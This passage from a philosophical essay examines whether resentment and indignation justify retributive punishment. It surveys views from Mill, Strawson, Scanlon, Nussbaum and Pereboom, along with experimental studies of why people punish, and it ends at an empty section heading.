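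Mill adds that people's sense of justice leads them to contradictory views about punishment. One person says it is unjust to punish a man as an example to others, so we may punish him only for his own good. A second says that punishing an adult for his own good is despotism, and that only protecting others can justify punishment. The social reformer Robert Owen held that all punishment is unjust, because criminals did not make their own characters. Each starts from a principle that most people accept, and Mill does not see how any of them could refute the others without appealing to utility. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks justice is obvious, but it is less effective against Kant or Hegel, who argue for their principles.

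Mill and Smith disagree about the carer. Smith's spectator will probably be angry with her and think she deserves something even though punishing her would do no good. Mill can accept the anger, since she broke a rule that protects everyone. But he thinks the desire to see her suffer doesn't by itself justify punishing her, and that a just person should let the desire go if her punishment would benefit nobody. The feeling may well persist anyway. Mill notices a "secret hankering" for an eye for an eye even in countries that have abandoned the practice.

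### Gibbard, Prinz and Nichols

Mill remarks in passing that we do not call an act wrong unless we think the person ought to suffer for it, whether through the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a similar thought in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, he holds that an act is wrong if the person who did it would be warranted in feeling guilty and others would be warranted in being angry with him. In Gibbard's view, someone who calls anger warranted is expressing acceptance of norms that allow it, not reporting a fact. So if a calm magistrate and her colleague disagree about the carer's theft, they disagree about when to be angry, even if neither of them is angry now.

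Jesse Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), ties the judgement more closely to the emotion. He thinks that to believe theft is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, a standing disposition to feel angry when others steal and guilty when one steals oneself. His view also allows for the calm magistrate, because a person can have a disposition without exercising it. A harder case is a woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful. She now thinks this is nonsense, but she still feels guilty when she dances and faintly indignant when her friends do. Gibbard can say that she does not judge dancing wrong, since she thinks her guilt is unwarranted, but Prinz has to say that some part of her still does. He also accepts that right and wrong vary with people's sentiments, so that if a community felt no anger or guilt about robbing outsiders, robbing them would not be wrong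 for that community.

Shaun Nichols makes a more modest claim in *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He argues that moral judgement normally involves both a body of rules and a set of emotional reactions, and that rules gain special force when they forbid what already upsets us. Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school both break rules, but even small children think that only the hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Nichols thinks this is because seeing someone in pain distresses us whatever the teacher says.

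Nichols tested this with a rule that forbids something upsetting but harmless. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking from it. They judged this more serious than ordinary bad manners, and wrong even if the host had said it was fine, which is closer to how people judge moral offences. People who are not easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. Nichols also compared a manual of manners that Erasmus wrote for boys in 1530 with modern etiquette, and found that its rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have survived than its other rules. So emotions may help explain which rules last as well as how seriously people take them.

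Nichols also uses evidence about children against Gibbard. By the age of three or four, children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, such as rules about pyjamas, but they do not seem to understand guilt until several years later. If so, they can hardly be judging that guilt would be warranted when they judge that an act is wrong. Gibbard could reply that a four-year-old has only a rough forerunner of the adult idea of wrong. That is plausible, but he would then need to explain why the forerunner works so much like the adult idea.

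However, Nichols's account is incomplete as a theory of retribution. If distress at suffering gives force to the rule against hurting people, it should also count against hurting the carer. He also needs anger to explain why anyone wants to punish her, and he takes this up in his later defence of retributive norms.

### Does indignation presuppose a wrong?

Since indignation is anger at a wrong, anyone who wants to explain wrongness by means of it runs into trouble:

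1. To judge the theft wrong is to judge that it merits indignation.
2. Indignation is anger at something one judges to be wrong.
3. So to judge the theft wrong is to judge that it merits anger at something one judges to be wrong.

Someone who lacked the idea of wrong could not learn it from this. Hume found the same fault in people who defined justice by property and property by justice, and called it a "deceitful method of reasoning". The second premise is plausible. According to *The Retributive Sentiments*, resentment and indignation combine an emotional reaction with an appraisal of the wrongdoer's faults. If the auditor learned that the money was a gift but stayed furious, we would hardly still call her indignant.

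The circularity objection does not apply to every sentimentalist. Nichols is not defining wrongness, and a baby can be upset by another baby's crying without any idea of wrong. Mill also avoids circularity, even though he says that a just person "considers whether an act is blameable" before resenting it, because he uses utility to judge what is blameable and gives resentment no part in deciding what is wrong.

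Smith also requires disapproval to come first, but by this he means a failure of sympathy. The spectator imagines being the carer, holding the old man's bank card, and finds that he cannot share her motives. The spectator need not have already judged that she did wrong.

Gibbard and Prinz need a way to identify anger and guilt without mentioning wrongs. Prinz holds that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that upbringing teaches people to feel them in response to particular kinds of behaviour. A child who gets angry when someone snatches her toy comes to feel that anger at stealing in general. Gibbard identifies the two emotions partly by how one affects the other. Guilt makes people apologise and make amends, which tends to calm the anger of others.

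Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have worked out this sort of reply most fully, though mainly for values such as the funny and the shameful. They distinguish natural emotions from cognitive sharpenings. We can identify natural emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust, by what triggers them, how they feel and what they make people do. They also persist when people's judgements conflict with them. A passenger who knows that flying is safe may still be terrified as the plane takes off, so his fear can't consist in judging that he is in danger. A cognitive sharpening is a natural emotion that we pick out by the thought that comes with it. If we called anger at people who push into queues "queue rage", we would not have discovered a new emotion. In the same way, indignation may just be anger together with the thought that someone has done wrong. The sentimentalist can then start from plain anger,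 which a toddler can feel, and the second premise is true only of the sharpened kind.

Plain anger is much too broad to explain a sense of justice. A shopkeeper may be angry with a rival who bakes better bread, though the rival has not wronged him. Calling his anger unwarranted helps only if we know what would warrant it. Usefulness would not, since anger at a saint would be useful to the shopkeeper if a millionaire paid him for it, but it would still be unwarranted. D'Arms and Jacobson would say that anger has to fit its object, as fear fits something dangerous. But if we then say that anger fits a wrong, the account is circular again, because it relies on the idea of a wrong that it was meant to explain.

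Smith offers a way to narrow anger down without using the idea of wrong. An onlooker who imagined himself first as the rival and then as the shopkeeper would easily share the rival's motives, so he would not share the shopkeeper's anger. He would share the old man's anger at the carer. But the procedure requires an onlooker whose sympathies are not biased. In a village that despises foreigners, people with no stake in a quarrel may be furious with a foreigner who answers back, and find his motives insolent. Smith would say that these people have not really put themselves in the foreigner's place. That is probably true, but Smith must show it without first assuming that the foreigner did nothing wrong.

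The British philosopher David Wiggins accepted the circle. In his view, the idea of wrong and the feelings that go with it developed together, and we cannot explain either without mentioning the other. He compares this with explaining red by saying that red things look red to people with normal sight, which is circular but still connects the colour with human eyes. He may be right about indignation, but he gives up trying to build justice out of something simpler, and a retributivist could agree that people who recognise a wrong tend to be indignant about it.

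## Is holding someone responsible a matter of feeling?

Like Wiggins after him, Strawson did not try to build resentment out of anything simpler. "Freedom and Resentment", which he published in 1962, leaves aside where such feelings come from and asks what life would be like without them. His subject is free will. Determinism is roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including people's choices. If it is true, events from before the carer's birth made it certain that she would rob the old man, and it may then seem unfair to blame her. (Strawson counts himself among the philosophers who do not know exactly what determinism is.)

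Strawson gives the name "optimists" to people who are untroubled by determinism. They defend blame and punishment on the ground that both improve behaviour, and can do so whether or not determinism is true. Pessimists reply that this is the wrong sort of reason. They think we punish a thief because she deserves it, and that she can deserve it only if she chose freely in a sense that determinism rules out. Strawson agrees that the optimists have left something out, but he thinks ordinary human attitudes can supply it without any special kind of freedom.

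### Excusing the act and exempting the person

We expect some goodwill from the people we deal with, or at least no contempt, and we tend to resent them when they seem not to show it. So when someone treads on your hand, it matters a great deal whether he meant to. Forgiveness involves the same attitudes. When we ask for it, we admit that others could properly resent the attitude we showed, and we renounce that attitude. Someone who forgives us accepts this and gives up the resentment.

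Suppose the auditor confronts the carer, who says her brother threatened to kill her unless she took the money. If this is true, the withdrawals did not show the contempt for the old man that they seemed to, and the auditor has no reason to be indignant about them. But the auditor can still treat the carer as someone who answers for what she does. If the carer used the threat as cover to take an extra thousand pounds for herself, the auditor can be indignant about that.

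Suppose instead that the carer had a psychotic delusion that voices on the radio were ordering her to empty the account. This plea is more about the carer than the withdrawals. It suggests that, at least for now, we should not make the ordinary demand for goodwill on her at all. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic". Philosophers now usually say that pleas like these exempt a person, whereas pleas like the brother's threat excuse an act.

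We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude to someone who is exempt, seeing her as a person to manage, treat or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says that you can talk to such a person, and even negotiate with her, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with her. For example, a nurse on a dementia ward who agrees with a patient that his train will be along soon is only pretending to discuss the train with him.

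We can look at ordinary adults this way too. A man who works on a complaints line may stop hearing the insults as insults and think only about how to calm the caller. Strawson thinks this can be a refuge from the strains of involvement, but that nobody can keep it up for long. Parents are somewhere in between, because telling off a small child is partly training and partly a rehearsal for real blame.

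### Could people give up resentment?

Strawson argues that determinism, if true, would not show that we should take the objective attitude to everyone all the time. He says it would not give everyone an excuse, since it does not imply that people who do harm never know what they are doing or always act under pressure. It would not exempt everyone either, because we exempt people for being abnormal or immature, and it would be a contradiction to say that everybody is abnormal.

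This last step seems too quick. If a chemical in the water supply destroyed everyone's ability to control their impulses, having no self-control would be normal, but we would have no more reason than before to resent people who lacked it. So what exempts people seems to be an incapacity, and a pessimist can say that determinism leaves us all with one. Strawson could answer that the carer had the capacities we normally look for, since she knew whose money it was and nothing made her take it. He also points out that when we stop resenting a deranged man, it is never because we have come to believe that his behaviour was determined.

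Strawson puts more weight on the claim that we could not give these attitudes up. We would lose gratitude, forgiveness and adult love as well as resentment, and he finds it practically inconceivable that a philosophical theory could make us do this. He thinks that asking whether it would be rational to give them up, even if we can't, misunderstands how deep they go. We can criticise particular attitudes, for example by telling the old man's daughter that she is angrier than the theft warrants, but the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it to our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which we never chose, though we can refine it. If we could choose, he says, we should consider what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would have no bearing on the choice.

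Readers disagree about which of these points Strawson's argument depends on. Hieronymi (2020) writes in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* that many think it depends on a psychological incapacity, while others think it depends on the idea that we can't use the concepts a practice creates to judge the whole practice. She thinks neither reading fits the text well. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as, among other things, a consequentialist.

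The argument that we can't help having these attitudes is weak on its own, because some people can't help being terrified of spiders, and this doesn't show that spiders are dangerous. Weighing what we would gain and lose by giving the attitudes up is more promising, but it leaves open whether we might do better to keep some and give up others, especially those that lead to punishment.

### Indignation and the acceptance of punishment

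Near the end of the lecture, Strawson extends his account from personal resentment to punishment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When we are indignant with someone, we partly withdraw our goodwill from her.
2. Part of ordinary goodwill is wanting people to be spared suffering where possible, so we now want this less for her.
3. We are therefore prepared to accept her suffering as a punishment. If she feels guilty, she may accept it too, as her due.

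Strawson says that this acceptance is "all of a piece" with indignation. He thinks we withdraw goodwill from the carer because we still regard her as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. We would not do this to someone we saw only as a danger. Hegel said something similar about honouring the thief, though he appealed to her reason rather than to anyone's feelings.

He adds that the people who accept a punishment need not be boiling with indignation at the time, and that he isn't suggesting we should accept procedures we know to be wholly useless. It is hard to say how the second qualification applies to the carer, because trying and sentencing thieves is generally useful, but sentencing her would be useless.

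Strawson's account of punishment has embarrassed many of his admirers. The American philosopher Gary Watson worried in 1987 that if holding people responsible involves a desire for retribution, anyone who doubts retribution must also doubt responsibility. He suggested that we could in principle hold people responsible without retributive sentiments, and pointed to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted the people who wronged them without wanting to hurt them. Burms, Cuypers and De Mesel (2024), in *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution*, think this misreads Strawson's lecture, and that punishment was part of its subject from the first page. They agree with Maria Alvarez that Strawson asks only for acquiescence, which may be extremely reluctant, as when a mother accepts that her son has to go to prison but cries all the way home from court.

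This makes the view more humane but less useful as a defence of punishment. If a stranger insults you, you might not feel like helping him look for his keys, but that doesn't entitle you to throw them in the river. Similarly, a withdrawal of goodwill might explain why we wouldn't go out of our way to spare the carer some misfortune, but a prison sentence is something we would have to inflict on her. As Hanna argued, resentment and indignation do not commit anyone to inflicting it.

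Burms and colleagues reply that blame always causes some social or psychological suffering, so blaming and punishing cannot be sharply separated. Blame probably does hurt. But a doctor who tells a man that he has ruined his liver also hurts him, and she is not punishing him, because she does not aim to hurt him. They also stress that resentment is personal, whereas an indignant person speaks for a group that shares the demand. That may help explain why the state, rather than the old man's daughter, should respond to the theft, but not why it should respond with hard treatment.

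### Why not condemn with words?

Feinberg's 1965 essay "The Expressive Function of Punishment" gives the best reasons for thinking that the state must at least condemn. If a pilot fires on a foreign aircraft over international waters, his government can disown the act by punishing him. If it does nothing, people will conclude that it approved. Texas law at the time allowed a husband to kill a man he caught in bed with his wife, and Feinberg thought that by not punishing such killings, the state expressed its acceptance of them. But when the state imprisons an offender, in a phrase that Primoratz quotes, "the very walls of his cell condemn him".

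But Feinberg saw that we might be able to condemn criminals without imprisoning them. He imagined an elaborate public ritual, with music and drama, that would condemn a criminal as solemnly as possible and do nothing else to him. If imprisonment expresses condemnation only by convention, as black clothes express grief in some countries and white clothes in others, we could adopt a different convention, and we seem to have a strong reason to do so because the present one makes people suffer.

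Skillen (1980), in *How to Say Things with Walls*, complained that the word "expression" covers several things we ought to examine separately. A man who bangs his fist on the table may just be letting off anger, while a man who writes a letter of complaint wants somebody to read it. A prison sentence might resemble either, and would need a different justification in each case.

Christopher Bennett compares the expression of blame to mourning, and has tried to show that the link between blame and hard treatment is more than a convention. In his view, a sentence should symbolise how sorry the offender ought to be, rather than how angry everyone else is. The court imposes a burden because people who are truly sorry take burdens on themselves.

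Königs (2013), in *The Expressivist Account of Punishment, Retribution, and the Emotions*, agrees that guilt makes people want to do more than repair the damage. If he killed his neighbour's cat, he would buy another one, but he would also apologise and invite the neighbour to dinner. He sees no reason why guilt must be expressed through hard treatment, unless guilty people deserve to suffer. If they do, that justifies punishing them, and the appeal to expression adds nothing. He also thinks the right to express an emotion is too weak to justify much harm. A woman whose husband has cheated on her has every reason to be angry, but she may not lock him up for a year, even if nothing else would express her anger as well.

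### Punishment as penance

The British philosopher Antony Duff thinks hard treatment is a way of communicating with offenders. *Injustice and the Right to Punish* (Duus-Otterström and Kelly, 2025) describes his view that the state punishes offenders to express disapproval and invite them to repent and reform. The court tells the carer that she did wrong, and undergoing her punishment lets her apologize in a way that others will take seriously. Duff thinks that words alone are too easy to ignore. A burden that lasts for months keeps the offender's attention on what she did when she would rather think about something else, much as a religious penance is supposed to. He hopes the punishment will reconcile her with the people she wronged.

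This escapes the objection about conventions, because Duff claims that hard treatment helps people to repent, not that only hard treatment can express blame. Whether it does help is an empirical question, and Königs doubts that it does. A man in prison may spend far more time thinking about the guards and the unfairness of his sentence than about his victim. Prison would also have to be better at producing repentance than gentler methods, such as a meeting between the offender and the victim's family. Duff can accept much of this, since he favours mediation, probation and community service for many crimes and counts them as punishments too. But if he puts more weight on what helps offenders to repent, he has less reason to insist that punishment be painful.

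The carer has already reformed. Duff could say that she still owes a public apology, and that a punishment would give it some weight. But if she had spent the last five years nursing strangers without pay because of what she did, it is hard to see what a court could add.

Duus-Otterström and Kelly point out another difficulty, which arises when the state itself is unjust. If the carer's employer had illegally underpaid her for years and the government had ignored her complaints, she might reasonably ask what entitles the government to lecture her about taking other people's money. Her objection does not obviously matter if punishment is only a way of giving her the suffering she deserves, but if punishment is a way of calling her to account, it matters a great deal who does it.

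Königs finally asks why indignation should make anybody want to punish. It makes sense for a frightened man to run away, since running makes him safer. A widow's mourning does not bring her husband back, but it isn't meant to, and it harms nobody. Indignation is about something that has already happened, and the wrongdoer's suffering does not undo it. Königs concludes that the desire to punish, though common, makes no sense as a response to the wrong.

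Smith's point that resentful people want the wrongdoer to be sorry may be part of the answer. It makes sense to want this, because remorse would change the attitude that made us angry, even though it cannot change the past. But on this account suffering matters mainly as a part of remorse or a way of coming to feel it, so the account would not give us a reason to imprison a carer who already lies awake thinking about the old man.

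### Blame without anger

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that blame need not involve emotion. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he says that a person is blameworthy if what she did shows something about her attitudes to others that impairs the relationships they can have with her. On his view, blaming her means judging that this is so and changing one's own attitudes to her accordingly.

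Suppose you learn that your friend Joe spent a party entertaining people with cruel jokes about you. You might stop confiding in him and no longer look forward to seeing him. You may also be furious, or you may only be sad. Scanlon thinks you blame Joe in either case.

The auditor has never met the carer, so it is less obvious what relationship could be impaired. Scanlon answers that we all stand in a moral relationship with each other. We are normally ready to trust strangers, to do them small favours and to be pleased when things go well for them. The auditor may stop being ready to do these things for the carer. She would not recommend the carer for a job or be pleased to hear that she had won the lottery. But Scanlon thinks we owe some things even to the worst wrongdoers, such as not injuring them and saving them from serious danger. He considers it morally indefensible to think it good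 that people suffer because they have done wrong. So his account, like Strawson's, includes a withdrawal of goodwill, but it stops well short of welcoming anyone's pain.

Scanlon also separates blame from the question of who should bear a loss. According to an essay in Boston Review, he holds that we can leave people to live with the consequences of their actions without holding them morally responsible. A man who ignores a flood warning may have to pay to replace his own carpets, though nobody thinks he is wicked.

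Several critics think that Scanlon's account leaves out something essential to blame. You might, purely out of prudence, stop lending money to a friend who gambles. This would change the relationship, but you would not necessarily be blaming him for anything. Scanlon can reply that this is not blame, because you have not judged that your friend cares too little about you. He has more difficulty explaining people who blame each other without changing their relationship. Susan Wolf describes families who shout at each other when one of them behaves badly and are as close as ever afterwards. They certainly seem to be blaming each other, and their blame seems to consist mostly of anger.

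On the other hand, the auditor's calm seems a poor reason to deny that she blames the carer. If she thinks the carer treated the old man with contempt, and would never leave her own father with the carer, then she blames the carer in an ordinary sense of the word. Perhaps "blame" covers both shouting and quietly withdrawing trust. If so, Scanlon is wrong to think he has described all blame, but right that people can hold someone responsible without feeling much. A machine might even be able to do so, if it could have relationships.

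### Payback

Martha Nussbaum goes further and argues that we would be better off without most anger. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she agrees with Aristotle that anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. She then asks what the angry person thinks this suffering would achieve. The old man's daughter may feel that it would somehow make up for the theft. Nussbaum calls this magical thinking, because nothing that happens to the carer will give her father back his last years or his money. Or the daughter may feel that the carer humiliated her family, and want to humiliate the carer in return. That could work, since lowering the carer would raise the family by comparison. But Nussbaum thinks that people who see a wrong mainly as a loss of rank care too much about rank.

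She thinks a reasonable person who notices this will soon turn from payback to what would do some good, such as better checks on people who look after the old. She makes an exception for a kind of anger that consists only of the thought that something is outrageous and that somebody should do something about it, which she finds in King's speeches. She also allows the state to punish in order to prevent crime.

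Hampton would object that more than rank is at stake. The daughter may be angry because the carer treated her father as if he did not matter, and she can mind this without wanting to be above anybody. Nussbaum answers that his dignity was never in danger, since nobody can lose it by being robbed. That is true, but the daughter can agree and still think that the carer denied his dignity and that it would be wrong to let this pass.

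In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan defends anger against the objection that it will only make things worse for the victims of injustice. She does not dispute that this is often true, but argues that anger may still be apt, meaning that it is a fitting response to a real wrong, as admiration is a fitting response to a great painting. If an employee's boss insults her and will sack her if she objects, she has a good reason to keep calm, but the insult may still merit anger. Srinivasan thinks that people in her position suffer a further injustice, because they have to choose between reacting as the wrong merits and looking after themselves.

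This does not by itself answer Nussbaum, who objects to anger's wish for the wrongdoer to suffer as well as to the damage that angry people do. But Srinivasan also denies that anger has to include that wish. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may be very angry and want only for him to recognise what he did. This seems true of a good deal of anger between friends, but it doesn't help the retributivist. If anger can be fully apt without any desire for the wrongdoer to suffer, we can be as angry with the carer as she deserves and still not want to send her to prison.

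### Quarantine

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think that nobody deserves to suffer for anything. Pereboom argues for this with a series of cases in which a man called Plum kills White for his own advantage. In one case neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In another they programmed him at the beginning of his life, and in a third his community rigorously trained him to be selfish. In the last case Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true. He understands what he is doing in every case and acts on his own desires. Most people would say he does not deserve blame when the neuroscientists control him, and Pereboom can find no difference between any case and the next that would make him deserve blame in the next one.

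If this argument works, Strawson was wrong to think that only an abnormal person could be exempt. A defender of Strawson might argue in reverse that the ordinary Plum seems fully responsible, so the manipulated Plum is responsible too. But few people will find it easy to believe that a man under remote control is responsible. Pereboom also denies that we would have to treat everyone as a patient. He thinks we could give up resentment and indignation and still feel hurt, protest, love people and ask them to change.

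He and Caruso would replace retribution with measures modelled on quarantine. A traveller who catches Ebola does not deserve to be shut in, but the state may isolate him because he would otherwise infect others. It should restrict him no more than necessary, look after him well and release him as soon as he is no longer infectious. They would treat violent offenders the same way. On their view, the carer should go home. Caruso, whose book *Rejecting Retributivism* came out in 2021, puts particular emphasis on preventing crime by dealing with causes such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

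Their critics reply that without desert we lose an important protection. Doctors isolate a carrier without waiting for him to infect someone. If a test showed that a man was very likely to commit murder, the model would seem to allow the state to lock him up before he had done anything. It also seems to allow a longer sentence for an incurable shoplifter than for a murderer who has killed the only person he ever wanted to kill.

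Pereboom and Caruso answer that people have a strong right to liberty, that shoplifting isn't harmful enough to override it for long, and that predictions of violence are too unreliable to justify locking up people who have committed no crime. These are good reasons for now, but the last holds only while the tests are unreliable. If they became very accurate, the man could still complain that he had not done anything.

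The two philosophers might say that the traveller with Ebola has not done anything either. But the traveller can't decide not to be infectious, whereas the man may still decide not to kill anyone. Locking the man up now means taking the objective attitude to him and treating his decision as a symptom. Negative retributivists can explain what is wrong with this, since they hold that courts may punish only the guilty. They can also agree that there is no reason to punish the carer.

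## Do people punish because they are angry?

Smith thought that resentment makes people want to punish, and Nussbaum largely agrees, though she regrets it, but neither tested the claim experimentally. Someone who wants the carer in prison may be angry with her, but he may also calmly believe that she deserves it, or hope to deter other carers from dishonesty. Asking him may not reveal his motive, because people in surveys tend to agree with every respectable reason for punishing and may not know which one motivated them. So psychologists usually vary one detail of a crime at a time and see how this affects the sentence people choose.

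### Desert or deterrence

In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) used the fact that desert and deterrence make different details of a crime relevant to its punishment. Someone who wants to deter crime should favour harsher penalties for crimes that are hard to detect, to make up for the low chance of being caught. A retributivist should ignore the chance of detection and consider how bad the crime was and why the offender did it.

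In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime. In one version, the offender had either embezzled money from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste to raise his profits, and the crime was either easy or very hard to detect. Another version compared an embezzler who gave the money to underpaid factory workers abroad with one who spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. A third varied how much publicity the sentence would get, because a punishment that nobody hears about deters nobody. The students rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. Across all three versions, the averages were:

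| | Less blameworthy crime | More blameworthy crime |
|---|---|---|
| Less need to deter | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need to deter | 4.17 | 5.46 |

One column corresponds to several months in jail and the other to slightly more than a year. The difference between the rows is too small to be meaningful.

A second experiment, with 329 students, tested whether students had simply overlooked the information about detection and publicity. They had noticed it, but it still made no difference to their sentences. The experimenters then asked 96 of these students to sentence the offender again, once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. The desert sentences were almost the same as the ones they had first given (3.7 against 3.8), while the deterrence sentences rose to 4.8, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. The students seem to have thought that deterrence just means punishing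 people more.

People still say they believe in deterrence. In a third experiment, 351 students supported both theories, and they wanted a company to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching the embezzler. But they wanted it to spend more on prevention when the embezzler had gambled the money away, and not when embezzlement was hard to detect. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar gap in nationally representative samples, where people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Carlsmith told Science News, in *Why people punish*, that "people don't seem to know why they punish".

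Dangerousness does not seem to explain the sentences people choose either. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) reports two experiments in which people gave longer sentences for more serious crimes but not to offenders who were more likely to reoffend. Pereboom and Caruso would confine people only to protect others, so they would have to persuade the public to think about sentencing quite differently.

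Carlsmith and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the seriousness of a crime has no place in deterrence theory. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought it worth inflicting more punishment to prevent a more harmful crime, so a Benthamite could also punish the polluter more than the embezzler. The better evidence against deterrence as the motive is that the chance of detection made no difference to how severely people punished.

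It is less clear that the students were angry. They rated how morally outraged they were, and in the first experiment these ratings, together with ratings of seriousness, statistically accounted for the whole effect of the crime on the sentence. In the second, outrage accounted for part of it. But the experimenters varied the crime, not the outrage. A student who thinks dumping toxic waste is vile will probably report more outrage and choose a longer sentence, even if the outrage doesn't affect the sentence. Someone might also say he is "morally outraged" just because he thinks the act was outrageous, while feeling very little.

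### Punishing in secret

The students' sentences were imaginary and cost them nothing. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) wanted to know whether people would pay to punish someone who would never find out they had been punished.

In an experiment in Zurich, 111 men each played the punisher in 54 games, with different strangers in each game. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 francs to a third player, the trustee. The money grew, and the trustee then chose whether to return half of it, a quarter or nothing. For example, if both players entrusted their money and it quadrupled, the trustee could keep all 40 francs. The punisher then received another 5 francs, which he could keep or spend on reducing the trustee's earnings. Every 10 centimes he spent reduced them by 20 centimes.

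In half the games, the trustee would learn that someone had punished him. In the other half, he would not be told, and he could not work it out from his earnings because he did not know how much the money had grown or how much the computer had returned on his behalf. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this. A punisher who cares only about deterrence should spend nothing extra on a selfish trustee in the hidden games, because a punishment the trustee doesn't know about can't deter him.

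The punishers were more likely to punish selfish trustees than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. To test whether they simply envied anyone who ended up with more money, some games had a computer decide how much the trustee returned. Punishers spent less on hidden punishment when the computer had decided that the trustee would keep their money than when the trustee had chosen to keep it. They also punished trustees who had cheated only the bystander, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker.

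Deterrence still had some influence. The men punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues point out that this extra punishment might be partly retributive, because learning from a letter that someone has punished him may hurt a man's feelings as well as teach him a lesson.

Afterwards the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence spent more when the trustee would find out, but the men's ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment. They may have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted retribution, or they may not have known that they did.

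This experiment is close to the carer's case because the punishment does no good and the punisher knows it. It shows that some people will pay to punish for retribution alone. But Crockett and colleagues did not measure anger, and someone who calmly believed that cheats deserve to lose money might have paid too.

However, the punishers spent more when the trustee had cheated them than when he had cheated the bystander. Desert can't easily explain this, since a man who keeps a stranger's 20 francs deserves the same punishment whoever the stranger is. We would expect it from resentment, which Smith thought was stronger in victims than in spectators. But other experiments suggest the opposite. PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014) describes a New York University study in which people were more likely to punish a non-violent offence when somebody else was the victim. We therefore can't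 conclude much from the difference in Zurich.

Some psychologists think that even secret punishment comes from a concern with deterrence. In *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough (2015) argues that revenge "wants deterrence". This is compatible with the hidden games if the claim is about why people evolved a taste for revenge. If anger evolved because it discouraged attackers, it may still make people hit back when nobody will be discouraged, much as Smith's hungry man wants his dinner without thinking about survival.

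Krasnow (2016) reports evidence that is harder for a retributivist to accept. When people in an experiment did not know how a wrongdoer would treat them, they inferred it from how he treated someone else, and these inferences predicted how much they punished him. When they did know, their punishment depended on how he treated them. If people were only giving wrongdoers what they deserved for mistreating others, whether the wrongdoer would be nice to the punisher should not matter so much.

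### Making people angry

Many economists study punishment with a public-goods game. For example, four players might each start with 20 coins, and every coin that someone puts into a common pot pays 0.4 coins to each of the four. The group gains because one coin becomes 1.6, but the contributor gets only 0.4 back, so each player earns the most by free riding, which means keeping his own coins and sharing in what the others contribute. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, found that cooperation flourished when players could pay to punish each other and broke down when they could not. Players punished even though they gained nothing by it, and Fehr and Gaechter concluded that the immediate cause was negative emotions towards free riders.

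Their evidence about emotions came from asking players how angry they would be with free riders in imaginary cases. The answers show that people expect to be angry with the sort of player they punish, but not that the anger makes them punish. Free riding could separately make people angry and convince them that the free rider owes something.

Provoking people and seeing whether they punish does not show that anger is the cause, because the provocation also gives them a reason to punish. *Distinct Brain Areas involved in Anger versus Punishment during Social Interactions* (2018) describes an experiment in which an unfair player took advantage of the participants and sent them insulting messages. They became angry, and they punished him when they could. In brain scans, one network was associated with feeling angry and another with controlling the punishment that followed, so how angry someone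 feels may not determine what he does.

A better test is to make people angry about one thing and then ask them to judge something unrelated. *Rage and reason* (Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) used this method. The experimenters told 133 students that they would take part in two separate studies. In the first, most of the students watched a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Before the clip, the experimenters told some students that the man had been properly punished and others that he had escaped punishment on a technicality. A third group wasn't told what happened to him, and a fourth didn't see the clip.

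In the second study, the students judged four people who had carelessly or recklessly harmed someone. In one story, Bill, a parking attendant hurrying to earn tips, leaves a car with a faulty brake in the first space he finds, at the top of a steep hill. The car rolls away and hits the reader, who spends six months in a wheelchair. None of the students guessed what the experimenters were testing.

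The three groups who saw the clip were about equally angry. Among students who believed the attacker had escaped punishment, angrier students were much harsher towards Bill and the others, and differences in anger accounted for about half of the variation in harshness. In the other groups, anger had almost no relation to harshness.

The news that the attacker had escaped seems to have linked the students' anger to their verdicts, since the experimenters decided at random who heard it. Irritable people may be both easier to anger and keener on punishment, but if that were the whole explanation, the angrier students should have been harsher in every group, which they were not.

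But only 29 students heard that the attacker had escaped. Goldberg and colleagues report that harshness followed anger more closely in this group, not that the group was harsher on average. They also say that these angry students stopped paying attention to whether Bill and the others had intended harm. In the other groups that saw the clip, students gave more punishment to people who seemed to have acted more intentionally. In this group, the link between intention and punishment weakened from 0.43 to 0.26 once the analysis allowed for anger, and was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, this is weak evidence that the link had disappeared.

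The result is evidence against the simple idea that anger has to be released somewhere. The students who heard that a court had punished the attacker were just as angry, but their anger did not affect how they treated Bill. A retributivist may find this encouraging, because it suggests that the anger was about an unpunished wrong and stopped affecting students' judgments once someone had put the wrong right. But punishing Bill does not put the beating right. If anger about the attacker made students harsher to Bill, some of the punishment they gave him had nothing to do with what he deserved.

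### Gruesome details and the victim's pain

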